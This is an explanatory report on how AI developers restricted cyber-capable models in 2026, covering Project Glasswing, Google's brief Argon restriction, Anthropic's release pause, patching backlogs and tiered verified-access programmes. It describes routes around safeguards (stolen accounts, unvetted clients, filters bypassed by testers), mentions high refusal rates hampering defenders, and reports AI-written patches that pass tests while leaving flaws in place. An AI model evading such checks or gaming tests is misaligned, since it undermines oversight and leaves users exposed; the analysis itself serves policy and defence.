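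On 2 June Anthropic announced that it would admit about 150 more organisations from more than 15 countries, after discussions with its partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government. According to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company looked for organisations where a successful attack on their software could be catastrophic. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new group included organisations in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, which the first group had covered poorly. Each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before receiving access, since a careless partner could let the model's abilities reach attackers.

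Choosing partners by how many people they serve lets a small programme protect a large population. When a supplier fixes its software, thousands of customers can install the fix without using the model. This helps less with software that an organisation has written only for itself. Anthropic acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, but even the enlarged programme had only about 200 partners.

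The restriction also hurt users who had no interest in hacking. Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model, and by withholding it to control its hacking ability, Anthropic also withheld large improvements in programming and research assistance.

Anthropic did not plan to ever release Mythos Preview to the general public, but it aimed to offer later models of similar ability once it had safeguards that could reliably stop cyber misuse. In June it said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had such safeguards, which would have to block attackers without also blocking defenders. Anthropic then sold one model in two forms: Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that blocked high-risk cyber and biology work, and Claude Mythos 5, without those blocks, for trusted partners. This gave the public most of the model's ordinary uses while keeping the dangerous ones restricted.

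### A decision outside the written policy

Anthropic's management chose to withhold Mythos Preview, although the company's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it. In a footnote to the system card, Anthropic states that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements".

The rest of the assessment is consistent with the footnote. Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophe to be low in every area the policy covered. It thought the risk from new kinds of chemical and biological weapons would stay low even if it released the model to the public, but it was substantially uncertain. It also concluded that the model did not cross the threshold for automated research, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. By Anthropic's own account, the thresholds would not have prevented it from selling Mythos Preview to everyone, since none of them covered cyberattacks.

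The arrangement is defensible. A policy on catastrophic risk need not cover every danger, and Anthropic's managers could be, and were, more careful than the policy required. Still, the policy did not cover the first danger that led Anthropic to withhold a finished model, so someone who had read only the policy could not have predicted the company's most important access decision of the spring.

A decision made outside the policy is also easier to undo. If Anthropic had opened Mythos Preview to all customers a week later, it would have broken no written promise about access, and outsiders would have had no agreed test for whether the danger had passed. The condition Anthropic gave in June, "highly robust safeguards", does not define how robust the safeguards must be.

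The policy did impose a duty to publish. When Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those in its latest Risk Report, it must explain how the new model changes the analysis. *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos*, a post on a forum for AI safety debate, accuses the company of missing the deadline for this. The system card contained such a discussion, so the complaint is only about timing. The critic could make it because Anthropic had written down a duty and a deadline. The policy set no rule on how many partners to admit, so nobody could accuse Anthropic of a breach there.

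A written threshold does not necessarily lead to a stricter decision. OpenAI's framework covers cyberattacks, yet the company put Astra on general release two days after giving it the highest rating. Anthropic had no written threshold for cyberattacks but kept Mythos Preview restricted.

### Google's 13-day restriction

Google announced its Gemini 4 Argon model on 30 September 2026 and at first gave it only to a small group of trusted cybersecurity defenders. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) described the model as withheld from the public "for now". Mills's *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (2026) reported that Google was also taking part in the US government's voluntary process for examining models before release. Google's staff had been using Argon for weeks.

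Google promised to widen access after more testing, once it was satisfied that the model was robust enough (Schenck, 2026, *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*). Subscribers to AI Ultra, its most expensive plan, and businesses paying to use the API would get access first. Google had already set API prices at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens (tokens are short pieces of text). On 13 October, it opened Argon to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*).

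The restriction lasted 13 days. It had a price list and a set order for giving customers access from the start, so it was closer to a staged release than to Anthropic's treatment of Mythos Preview. Defenders had some time to look for serious flaws, but probably too little to fix many of them and get the fixes to users. The protection was also limited because OpenAI had made GPT-6 Astra generally available four weeks before Google's announcement, so attackers who could get past Astra's safeguards did not need to wait for Argon.

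### Anthropic's pause on new releases

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced two decisions that news reports often treated as one. The first was to delay pretraining for at least six weeks. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) noted that Amodei might extend the delay if safety and security had not improved enough by January.

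Anthropic's second decision was to pause the general release of new advanced models. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the aim is to keep safety and security measures in step with development. The pause will last until Anthropic has better systems for flagging harmful use, according to WORLD's *Anthropic pauses widespread release of new advanced AI models* (2026). The six-week figure therefore applies to the training delay, while the length of the release pause depends on Anthropic's progress with these systems.

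Existing customers kept the models they already had. The pause covers only general release, so it does not by itself prevent Anthropic from giving a new model to selected partners, as the company did with Mythos Preview.

Anthropic also made this choice voluntarily, since its policy did not require it to pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the company's chief executive described its recent measures as first steps towards a framework that he wanted legislators to adopt, and he hoped to "formalize" them over time. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that his proposals for legislation included blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Such a law would require pauses that Anthropic's policy leaves to its managers' discretion.

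| Case | What prompted it | Who had access | Condition for wider release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Fear of fake news, impersonation and automated abuse | Four research institutions, for the full model | Partners' findings, and no serious misuse of smaller versions |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Working attacks in tests | Staff and about 50 partners, with about 150 more from June | None for this model; reliable cyber safeguards for later ones |
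| Gemini 4 Argon, September 2026 | Safety concerns, with testing unfinished | Staff and a small group of cyber defenders | More testing, which took 13 days |
| Anthropic's release pause, November 2026 | Safeguards falling behind the models | Customers keep existing models | Better systems for flagging harmful use |

### The charge that withholding is marketing

A company that calls its model too dangerous to release is also advertising how powerful the model is. Few outsiders can check the claim, because the company controls who can test the model. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, called such statements "a great way to build buzz around a new model".

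The charge dates back at least to GPT-2. The Gradient's *OpenAI*, an essay urging the company to publish the model, described a flurry of news coverage about AI research becoming too dangerous to release. EFF, a digital rights group, objected that OpenAI had hinted at dangers without backing them up. Oren Etzioni, who led the Allen Institute for AI, welcomed the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". The later lack of evidence of misuse partly supports these critics, but it does not show that OpenAI was insincere. The company could not have known the outcome in February, and its partners did find ways to abuse the model.

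Anthropic had more to gain from publicity in November 2026. Its shares had begun trading 11 days before it announced the pause, after it raised $81 billion in the largest share offering on record. They rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). The company also needed to repair its reputation. Earlier that month, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and more than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading.

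The rise in the share price shows that caution did not frighten investors, but it is little help in explaining why Anthropic acted. Investors may have liked the prospect of fewer accidents, or they may have thought the pause would cost little because Claude Fable 5.2 already topped the rankings. If the second explanation is correct, the pause is weaker evidence that Anthropic made a sacrifice. A market leader can stop releasing new models for a while and still sell the best one, whereas a company in third place would lose customers.

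Google's restricted launch also had commercial advantages. The company had missed its promised June date for a major new model, and its last flagship was almost a year old. Announcing Argon thirteen days before most customers could use it allowed Google to publish favourable test scores without immediate challenge. On the day of the announcement, Bloomberg reported that some Google employees had found the model disappointing, which Google denied.

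The evidence for Mythos Preview is much stronger, because outsiders could check some of it. Willison found the fix for the OpenBSD bug, dated 25 March, and saw that the surrounding code was 27 years old. Two well-known programmers had also noticed a change in the quality of AI-assisted security reports. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who helps maintain Linux, said the reports had been mostly worthless until about a month earlier and were now "good, and they're real". Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used tool curl, was spending hours a day on them. Their comments concern AI tools in general, so they make Anthropic's account more believable but do not confirm what Mythos Preview itself could do.

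Anthropic's partners provided more direct evidence that the danger was real. According to Anthropic, by June they had used the model to find more than 10,000 serious flaws. The partners included Google and Microsoft, which sell competing AI products and had little reason to exaggerate what a rival's model could do. Five months after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI found similar abilities in its own model, Astra, which also made it less likely that Anthropic had invented the danger.

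In his main reply, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company had often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. The claim is plausible for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic could have sold to any business that wanted a better coding model. The $100 million in credits is weaker evidence of sacrifice, because the credits were for Anthropic's own model and probably cost the company less than their stated value.

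Publicity is a poor explanation for Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview from the public, though it could explain why the company announced the model so prominently. A shorter restriction, like Google's, would have attracted similar attention and let Anthropic start selling the model within weeks. Willison, who was not among the partners, thought the security risks were credible and accepted the wait as "a reasonable trade-off".

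## How long a head start lasts and what defenders gain

Anthropic justified restricting Claude Mythos Preview mainly by saying that defenders would have time to repair important software before attackers had a comparable model. The argument depends on four claims: the model can do something dangerous that available models cannot, rivals will take a roughly predictable time to match it, defenders will use that time to repair software, and the restriction will keep the ability from attackers in the meantime.

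### How new the capability was

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up at a time when AI hacking skills were already improving fast. The model solved 73% of expert-level exercises, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. It was also the first to complete The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, but the network had no active defenders, so the result is little evidence of how the model would perform against well-protected organisations.

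Critics doubted that anyone needed Mythos Preview to find the flaws Anthropic had publicised. One of them, Stanislav Fort, founded AISLE, which runs its own AI system for finding software flaws. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he gave eight cheap models the single FreeBSD function that contained Mythos Preview's best-known find, with some background on how the function worked. All eight found the error at the first attempt, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was harder. One model recovered the full chain of reasoning, but another classified the code as secure.

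Spotting an error in one function is much easier than searching a whole codebase for it. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the models were told where to look and given hints about the flaw. Fort later showed six models the function before and after its repair, three times each. All six found the flaw in the old code every time, but only one recognised in every run that the new code was safe. The others would produce many false alarms across an entire operating system. Fort acknowledges that the experiments do not show open models finding and exploiting such a flaw unaided, but argues that a well-designed system around a cheap model can narrow the search and catch the model's mistakes.

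AISLE's discoveries in real software support this argument better than the isolated tests do. AISLE says that it and Anthropic each found three of the FreeBSD flaws published in the same release cycle, but this count doesn't account for severity, cost or unpublished finds. Another company, Vidoc Security, attempted a replication using GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 with an open coding agent. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* concludes that the two companies' work undermines the idea that only Mythos Preview could find such flaws, but does not dispute the model's overall performance.

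In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier says it is "just not true" that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models. Mozilla's results suggest otherwise. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, but that would have to explain a very large difference.

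The evidence that Mythos Preview has a new capability is strongest for building attacks. In Anthropic's Firefox test, it produced far more working exploits than Opus 4.6. It also fitted a long attack on FreeBSD into a small space by splitting it across 15 requests. None of the models Fort tested proposed that method, though some suggested alternatives that Fort did not try. Defenders mostly need to find and repair flaws, which public models can often help them do, while attackers need working exploits. Withholding Mythos Preview therefore probably hindered attackers more than it hindered defenders outside the programme.

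### How quickly rivals caught up

By 30 April, 23 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found it comparable, and GPT-5.5 was already on general release (Willison, 2026). Anthropic's staff had begun using Mythos Preview on 24 February, so the company had a head start of at most 65 days, and its partners had at most 23.

The comparison depends on which version of Mythos Preview AISI used. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5, and that the newer version also completed a second network that no model had solved. Ten attempts are too few for a precise ranking, but Anthropic appears to have regained some of its lead. GPT-5.5's safeguards also kept ordinary customers from easily using its full ability.

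Open-weight models took longer. In July AISI estimated that they trailed the best closed models by 4 to 7 months in cyber capability, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Distillation may explain part of the narrowing. The 4-to-7-month range comes from two kinds of test. On short exercises, the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier, while on simulated networks it matched one almost seven months older. AISI relied more on the short exercises because it had only a few networks.

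That month the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model completed The Last Ones, a network test, once in 10 attempts. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that it scored 32.2% on writing exploits for Chrome's V8 software, compared with an average of 76.2% for the leading US models. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice in the 41 V8 tasks, whereas the leading models did so in 20 on average. It was catching up on the network test but still lacked the exploit-writing skill that had made Mythos Preview most dangerous.

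Moonshot released a stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October and published the weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), dated 8 December, compares it with Mythos 5, Anthropic's restricted model from June, on three new simulated networks. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that on one of these networks Kimi succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2. Each successful Kimi attack cost about $42, and the model refused none of the tasks. These networks also lacked active defenders, and the result does not show that Kimi writes browser exploits as well as Mythos 5 does.

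| Date in 2026 | What became available | Time since Anthropic's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 30 April | GPT-5.5, a closed model comparable on AISI's tests | 23 days |
| July | Kimi K3, able to complete The Last Ones once in 10 attempts | Over 3 months |
| November | Weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, comparable to Mythos 5 on new networks | About 7 months |

On 2 June Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI already had one by AISI's measure, and Moonshot published another about five months later. Such forecasts are hard to make partly because a rival can develop the capability without aiming for it. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI sees hacking skill as increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy.

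Rapid progress adds to the uncertainty. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. A developer can plan for a lead of some months over open-weight models, but after the spring of 2026 it has little reason to expect even a one-month lead over its closest rival.

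### What defenders did with the time

By 22 May, about six weeks after the announcement, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 400 such flaws and 1,600 less severe ones in its own systems. Palo Alto Networks shipped over five times as many patches as usual in its latest release. Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed.

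The public record is better for open-source software, which Anthropic scanned separately and whose maintainers are often volunteers. Figures from Anthropic's disclosure dashboard allow a comparison between May, when Coopersmith (2026) quoted them in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and November, when Cornelißen (2026) checked them in *Glasswing*.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
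|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by the model | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Between those dates, Anthropic sent maintainers about 650 reports a month, while the number of patched flaws rose by about 100 a month. Reports without a known patch rose from about 1,500 to almost 4,500.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a harsher account based on Anthropic's public ledger of individual flaws. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that the ledger had 7,349 entries: 217 marked fixed, 4,866 with maintainers, 193 awaiting disclosure, and the rest duplicates or withdrawn. Only 15 fixes had been added since September.

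VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, used the lower of two available counts, 217 fixes. Cornelißen explains that Anthropic's figure of 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have published a fix, whether or not they answered the report. Neither count includes repairs that partners made to their own products, so the 217 fixes should not be compared with the partners' 10,000 flaws. Nor should they be compared with all 37,966 candidates, most of which nobody has checked. Even by the higher count, maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the flaws reported to them.

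Human labour is the main constraint. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported over 29,000 candidate flaws, of which people had reviewed only about 6,000. Anthropic also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for them, which shifted the checking to the maintainers.

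Stenberg, the curl maintainer, received 45 vulnerability reports from Anthropic and had examined 34 by early November. Of those, 19 described no vulnerability, six described minor ones, and nine were still undecided. Anthropic reports that 94.2% of findings are valid, but this figure covers only the 6,376 that outside firms checked, and it counts as valid both duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix.

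Organisations that own the affected code can move faster. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own software. Careful checking also seems to help. Cornelißen's small scanning project verified each of its 120 findings before reporting it, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them.

AI can write patches too, but they need close review. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complicated flaws. Few of either model's patches closed every known route of attack without breaking the program. The models often repaired only some of the vulnerable code or added a check that passed the tests but left the cause in place. They may do better on routine repairs, because the six flaws were unusually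 difficult and some of the prompts contained incomplete or incorrect information.

The usual disclosure timetable is also slow compared with how quickly rival developers catch up. By convention, researchers publish a flaw 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after a patch appears if that comes sooner. OpenAI's model reached customers well within the first 90 days of Glasswing. Once a patch is out, users must still install it, and until they do, an attacker can study the patch to build an exploit, as researchers did in October using GLM-5.3 on a Firefox patch.

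### A worked example

How much a head start helps defenders depends on how fast they fix flaws as well as how long it lasts. Suppose defenders know of 10,000 equally serious flaws, fix 400 a month, and have six months before attackers get a comparable model. They would fix 2,400 flaws, leaving 7,600 open when the head start ends.

Doubling either the repair rate or the head start leaves 5,200 flaws open at that point. But a faster repair team keeps working at its higher speed after the restriction has stopped helping. The last column below shows the total time flaws stay open to attack, measured in flaw-months (one flaw open for one month).

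| Invented case | Fixed per month | Head start | Open when it ends | Months to fix the rest | Exposure afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 400 | 6 months | 7,600 | 19 | 72,200 flaw-months |
| Longer restriction | 400 | 12 months | 5,200 | 13 | 33,800 flaw-months |
| Faster repair | 800 | 6 months | 5,200 | 6.5 | 16,900 flaw-months |

Since the number of open flaws falls steadily to zero, the exposure is half the starting number times the months needed to fix them all. In the first case, this is 7,600 × 19 ÷ 2 = 72,200. Faster repair leaves half as much exposure as a longer restriction.

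A developer also has more influence over the repair of vulnerabilities than over the length of its lead, which depends on its rivals. Restricting Mythos Preview for a year would not have delayed GPT-5.5 or Kimi K3.1 Pro, but Anthropic could pay for more people to check reports and write patches.

The example makes the defenders' position look better than it is by assuming that nobody finds new flaws and that users install every fix immediately. However, it also treats all flaws as equal, when defenders can reduce the danger faster by repairing the worst ones first. If 500 of the 10,000 flaws posed most of the danger, a team that could identify them would fix those in about five weeks at the original rate.

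### Whether the restriction stopped attackers

VulnCheck found 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic by 9 November, about 0.5% of the 93,450 catalogued from all sources in 2026. Attackers had exploited two of the 442. VulnCheck takes this as evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but a successful defence would also produce a low number, since attackers gain less from a flaw that many users have already patched. The count includes only known attacks on flaws that Anthropic found, and it cannot show how many attacks a public release of Mythos Preview would have caused.

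Restricting one model also does not keep unrepaired flaws secret. Duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from 2 in September to more than 1,600 in November. VulnCheck's explanation is that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find and fix the same flaw. If other defenders can rediscover these flaws, attackers with similar tools probably can too.

The protection from withholding Mythos Preview therefore weakened in steps. Until late April, attackers had no public model of comparable ability. From then on, they could try to get past GPT-5.5's safeguards, and after Moonshot published its model's weights in November, they could use that model without safeguards. Over the same period, most defenders also lacked access to Anthropic's model. The restriction helped most clearly in its first weeks, when Glasswing's partners had the model and few others had anything like it.

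The newer GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have since opened another gap by breaking into AISI's hardest simulated network, which Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 both failed to do. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027.

### Why biology is different

The case for a head start is weaker in biology because defences take longer to develop and distribute. A maintainer can fix a program in two weeks and send the new version to millions of computers, but a vaccine has to be designed, tested in people, manufactured and distributed. During the COVID-19 pandemic, regulators authorised the first widely used vaccines about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. That was exceptionally fast, but still longer than the 4 to 7 months by which open-weight models lag behind frontier models in cyber capability.

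Defenders would also find a head start harder to use in biology than in cybersecurity. Glasswing's partners can run a model on their own code and get a list of errors to fix. A model that can design dangerous pathogens gives health authorities no comparable list, and preparing for one pathogen may offer little protection against another. Broader measures, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, improving ventilation and storing protective equipment, would help against many pathogens but take years to put in place. A restriction on biological capabilities therefore has to work mainly by withholding dangerous help for as long as possible.

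Defenders do have one advantage in biology. Making a weapon takes materials, equipment and practical skill as well as a computer, and each step gives the authorities a chance to notice. Özcan and colleagues nevertheless cite a broad expert consensus that future models will very likely provide significant help to people of average expertise in creating threats ranging from new pathogens to automated cyberattacks. They warn that without advance testing, society may discover the danger only after a model is released.

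No one knows how long a lead in biology would last. AISI says its cyber results don't support inferences about other capabilities, so the estimate of 4 to 7 months may not apply to biology. The lead might be longer, because developers can leave specialised material about pathogens out of the training data, whereas hacking skill comes from the ordinary programming ability that customers want. But developers of open-weight models would have to leave that material out too, since a single capable open-weight model trained on it would end the lead.

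## Access for verified users

Withholding Claude Mythos Preview from the public also kept it from most defenders. Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted to serve many more security workers without serving criminals, so they chose tiered access. This gives users different capabilities or safeguards depending on who they are and what they have shown about themselves. OpenAI had started Trusted Access for Cyber in February, and Anthropic started its Cyber Verification Program in April.

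### What an unverified user gets

Unverified customers get the public model with its strictest filters. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says these filters block "most cyber work" on the company's public models. The effect on most programmers is milder than that phrase suggests, because the October rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* let anyone use Claude to review code, look for flaws in their own programs, patch known problems and sort security alerts. The filters may interrupt malware analysis (taking hostile software apart to see how it works) and exploit validation (checking whether an attacker could really use a flaw), both of which security specialists do routinely.

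When a safeguard classifier catches a request, the service can pass it to another model instead of refusing it. Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5, the public model it launched in June. Caught requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and copying AI models went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. LeoDex's *Anthropic launches Claude Mythos 5 for cybersecurity, Fable 5 for public* reports that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

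Rerouting is gentler than refusal because a student with an innocent chemistry question still gets an answer, so developers can set the filter cautiously. But the 5% is an average over all customers, most of whom never ask about hacking or pathogens, so a specialist would be rerouted to the weaker model far more often. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were facing high refusal rates on models from several companies.

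### Why an accurate filter blocks so many honest users

These complaints would persist even with a good classifier, because honest requests far outnumber malicious ones. In a hypothetical example, a service receives a million security requests a day, of which 100 are malicious. Its classifier catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

The filter stops 95 malicious requests and misses 5. It also flags 2% of the 999,900 legitimate requests, or about 20,000, which is more than the company's staff can read. Fewer than one in 200 flagged requests is malicious, so the company cannot sensibly treat a flag as evidence of bad intent.

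Now suppose the company verifies the users who send 80% of the legitimate traffic and exempts them from the filter. The filter then checks only about 200,000 legitimate requests and wrongly flags about 4,000 of them. To get the same result by improving the filter instead, the company would have to cut its false alarm rate from 2% to 0.4% without missing more attacks.

However, an attacker who passes the checks also bypasses the filter. If verified accounts send 10 of the 100 malicious requests each day, those 10 get through, along with 5% of the other 90. The number missed rises from 5 to about 15 a day.

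| Invented case | Malicious requests stopped | Malicious requests missed | Legitimate requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter applies to everyone | 95 | 5 | About 20,000 |
| Verified users exempt, no attackers among them | 95 | 5 | About 4,000 |
| Verified users exempt, with 10 malicious requests among theirs | About 85 | About 15 | About 4,000 |

Verification is therefore worth having only if the checks keep out nearly all attackers, or if the company can catch them soon afterwards. The example overstates the risk of verification, since real programmes relax the filters for approved users rather than removing all of them. It also overstates how much protection the filter gives, because government testers have got past such filters.

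### From application to revocation

Anthropic publishes its procedure in the most detail. Its *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the rules in force in December. An organisation files a single application through someone who administers its account. That person must have a government photo ID ready and may have to take a live selfie. The organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number, and describes its security work. Independent researchers and volunteer maintainers can apply in their own names.

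Applicants ask for one of three tiers, which differ mainly in how much offensive work they permit. In the table below, penetration testing means trying to break into a system with its owner's permission, and red teaming is a broader exercise in which testers imitate a real attacker.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work permitted | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Penetration testing, red teaming, writing exploits | Offensive tests of critical systems such as power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers |
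| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Higher tiers require more evidence. For Defense Access, an organisation must prove its identity, describe its work and attest to basic account security. A company that wants Red Team Access for its own testers must also show that it has a serious security programme, name the team and its leader, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It must prove the team's skill through professional certificates, published work or a redacted report.

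Specialist testing firms can instead qualify with an accreditation or public credit for discovering a flaw. A small firm with neither can still qualify if it has been registered for a year, has at least two certified testers and can document a recent job. These rules are open to newcomers, but freelance testers who work alone cannot get Red Team Access.

Anthropic prefers evidence it can check in public registries, but it accepts the applicant's word for many security controls. For example, an organisation attests that it runs background checks and controls the devices its testers use. A careless applicant could attest to controls it does not properly maintain.

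If an applicant qualifies only for a lower tier, Anthropic grants that tier while it reviews the rest. On most business accounts, approval takes effect only when an administrator assigns the looser safeguards to particular staff or projects, and everyone else in the organisation keeps the ordinary ones. If a Red Team or Specialized customer exceeds its user limit in Anthropic's developer console, all its projects lose the special access until it is back within the limit.

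Some uses remain prohibited in every tier, including extortion, election interference, mass destruction of data and attacks that knock a service offline. Anthropic warns approved users that the filters may still block some permitted work.

Monitoring continues after approval. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that customers must by default let the company retain data for 30 days so that it can look for misuse. Automated systems flag suspicious activity, and people can review the flags. Retention is a drawback for security teams, whose requests may contain unpublished flaws in their own products. Eligible customers who were already exempt from retention can remain so, and Anthropic is preparing a system that runs the automated checks on data in the customer's own storage. Until that system is ready, Anthropic will have less data to examine if an exempt customer misuses the model.

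Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that violates its policies. Withdrawing access stops further use but cannot recover an exploit the user has already written.

### Stolen accounts, clients and the model itself

An attacker can get around the identity check by stealing the account of someone who passed it. Many of the rules exist to prevent this. Anthropic requires Defense Access customers to replace their API keys, the codes that programs use to log in, at least every seven days. On 15 December 2026, it will stop accepting long-lived keys in that tier and start requiring a form of login that a fake website cannot capture. OpenAI has required individual members to use hardware security keys since 1 September.

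Verifying a security firm does not verify its clients, so they are another route around the checks. Anthropic therefore approves client work separately. A firm may apply to run the model itself and deliver finished reports, or to sell a defensive product whose users cannot direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers write their own prompts. OpenAI bars members from extending their access to customers and refers firms that want to build such services to a separate partner programme.

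A model that exceeds its instructions can cause trouble even for an honest, careful user. In *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry risks from misalignment as well as misuse. It encourages members to have an automated reviewer examine risky actions before the model takes them, and to run the model away from live systems and the open internet.

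### Two ways to loosen a model

Once a user has passed the checks, the developer can loosen its safeguards by selling the same model with fewer filters around it or by training a separate, more permissive version.

Anthropic mainly uses the first method, and its current pair, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, still share one underlying model. On a benchmark of scientific computing tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks that trigger Fable's safeguards, so public users lose very little performance on that kind of work. For hacking and some protein design, Anthropic reports only the Mythos scores because the safeguards interfere with Fable's work on those tasks.

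Google's Fairwind Program similarly gives vetted defenders Gemini 4 Argon without the model's cyber guardrails, according to Shao (2026) in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*.

OpenAI uses both methods. Its programme, now part of a product suite called Daybreak, has had two tiers since August. Daybreak Blue removes the filters around the general model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Daybreak Red gives access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less and to perform better at certain security tasks.

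OpenAI compared the models by measuring how often each would carry out advanced requests, such as chaining several flaws into one attack or getting past a login check.

| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary customer | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

Removing the filters barely changed the result, because the general model had itself learned to refuse these requests. The test covers only the most sensitive work, so Blue may still be useful for ordinary defence. The result explains why OpenAI thought it needed a separate model. Researchers had complained about persistent refusals from GPT-5.5-Cyber, which had turned down more than two in five of these requests.

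The extra training increased the model's willingness to comply with requests more than its skill. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat Sol in one test of turning known flaws into working exploits, but Sol did better in a harder exploit test with the standard limit on attempts. Sol also scored higher at finding and reporting flaws, apparently because GPT-5.6-Cyber sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports.

The methods differ in how much protection remains when a filter fails. An attacker who gets past the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol still faces a model that refuses nearly all advanced requests. If most of the protection is in the filters, an attacker who gets past them gains much more. The designs overlap in practice, since Claude models also refuse some requests on their own. However, filters are easier to adjust. A company can restore them for one customer in moments or fit them to a new tier, but to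 change what the model itself refuses, it has to train, test and host a separate model.

When developers sell one model in several forms, the product names are also a poor guide to how dangerous the models are. On a test of simulated cyberattacks, Claude Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 67.6%, while the restricted Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7%. Opus 5.5 was available to the public, and only its safeguards kept people from using its full hacking ability.

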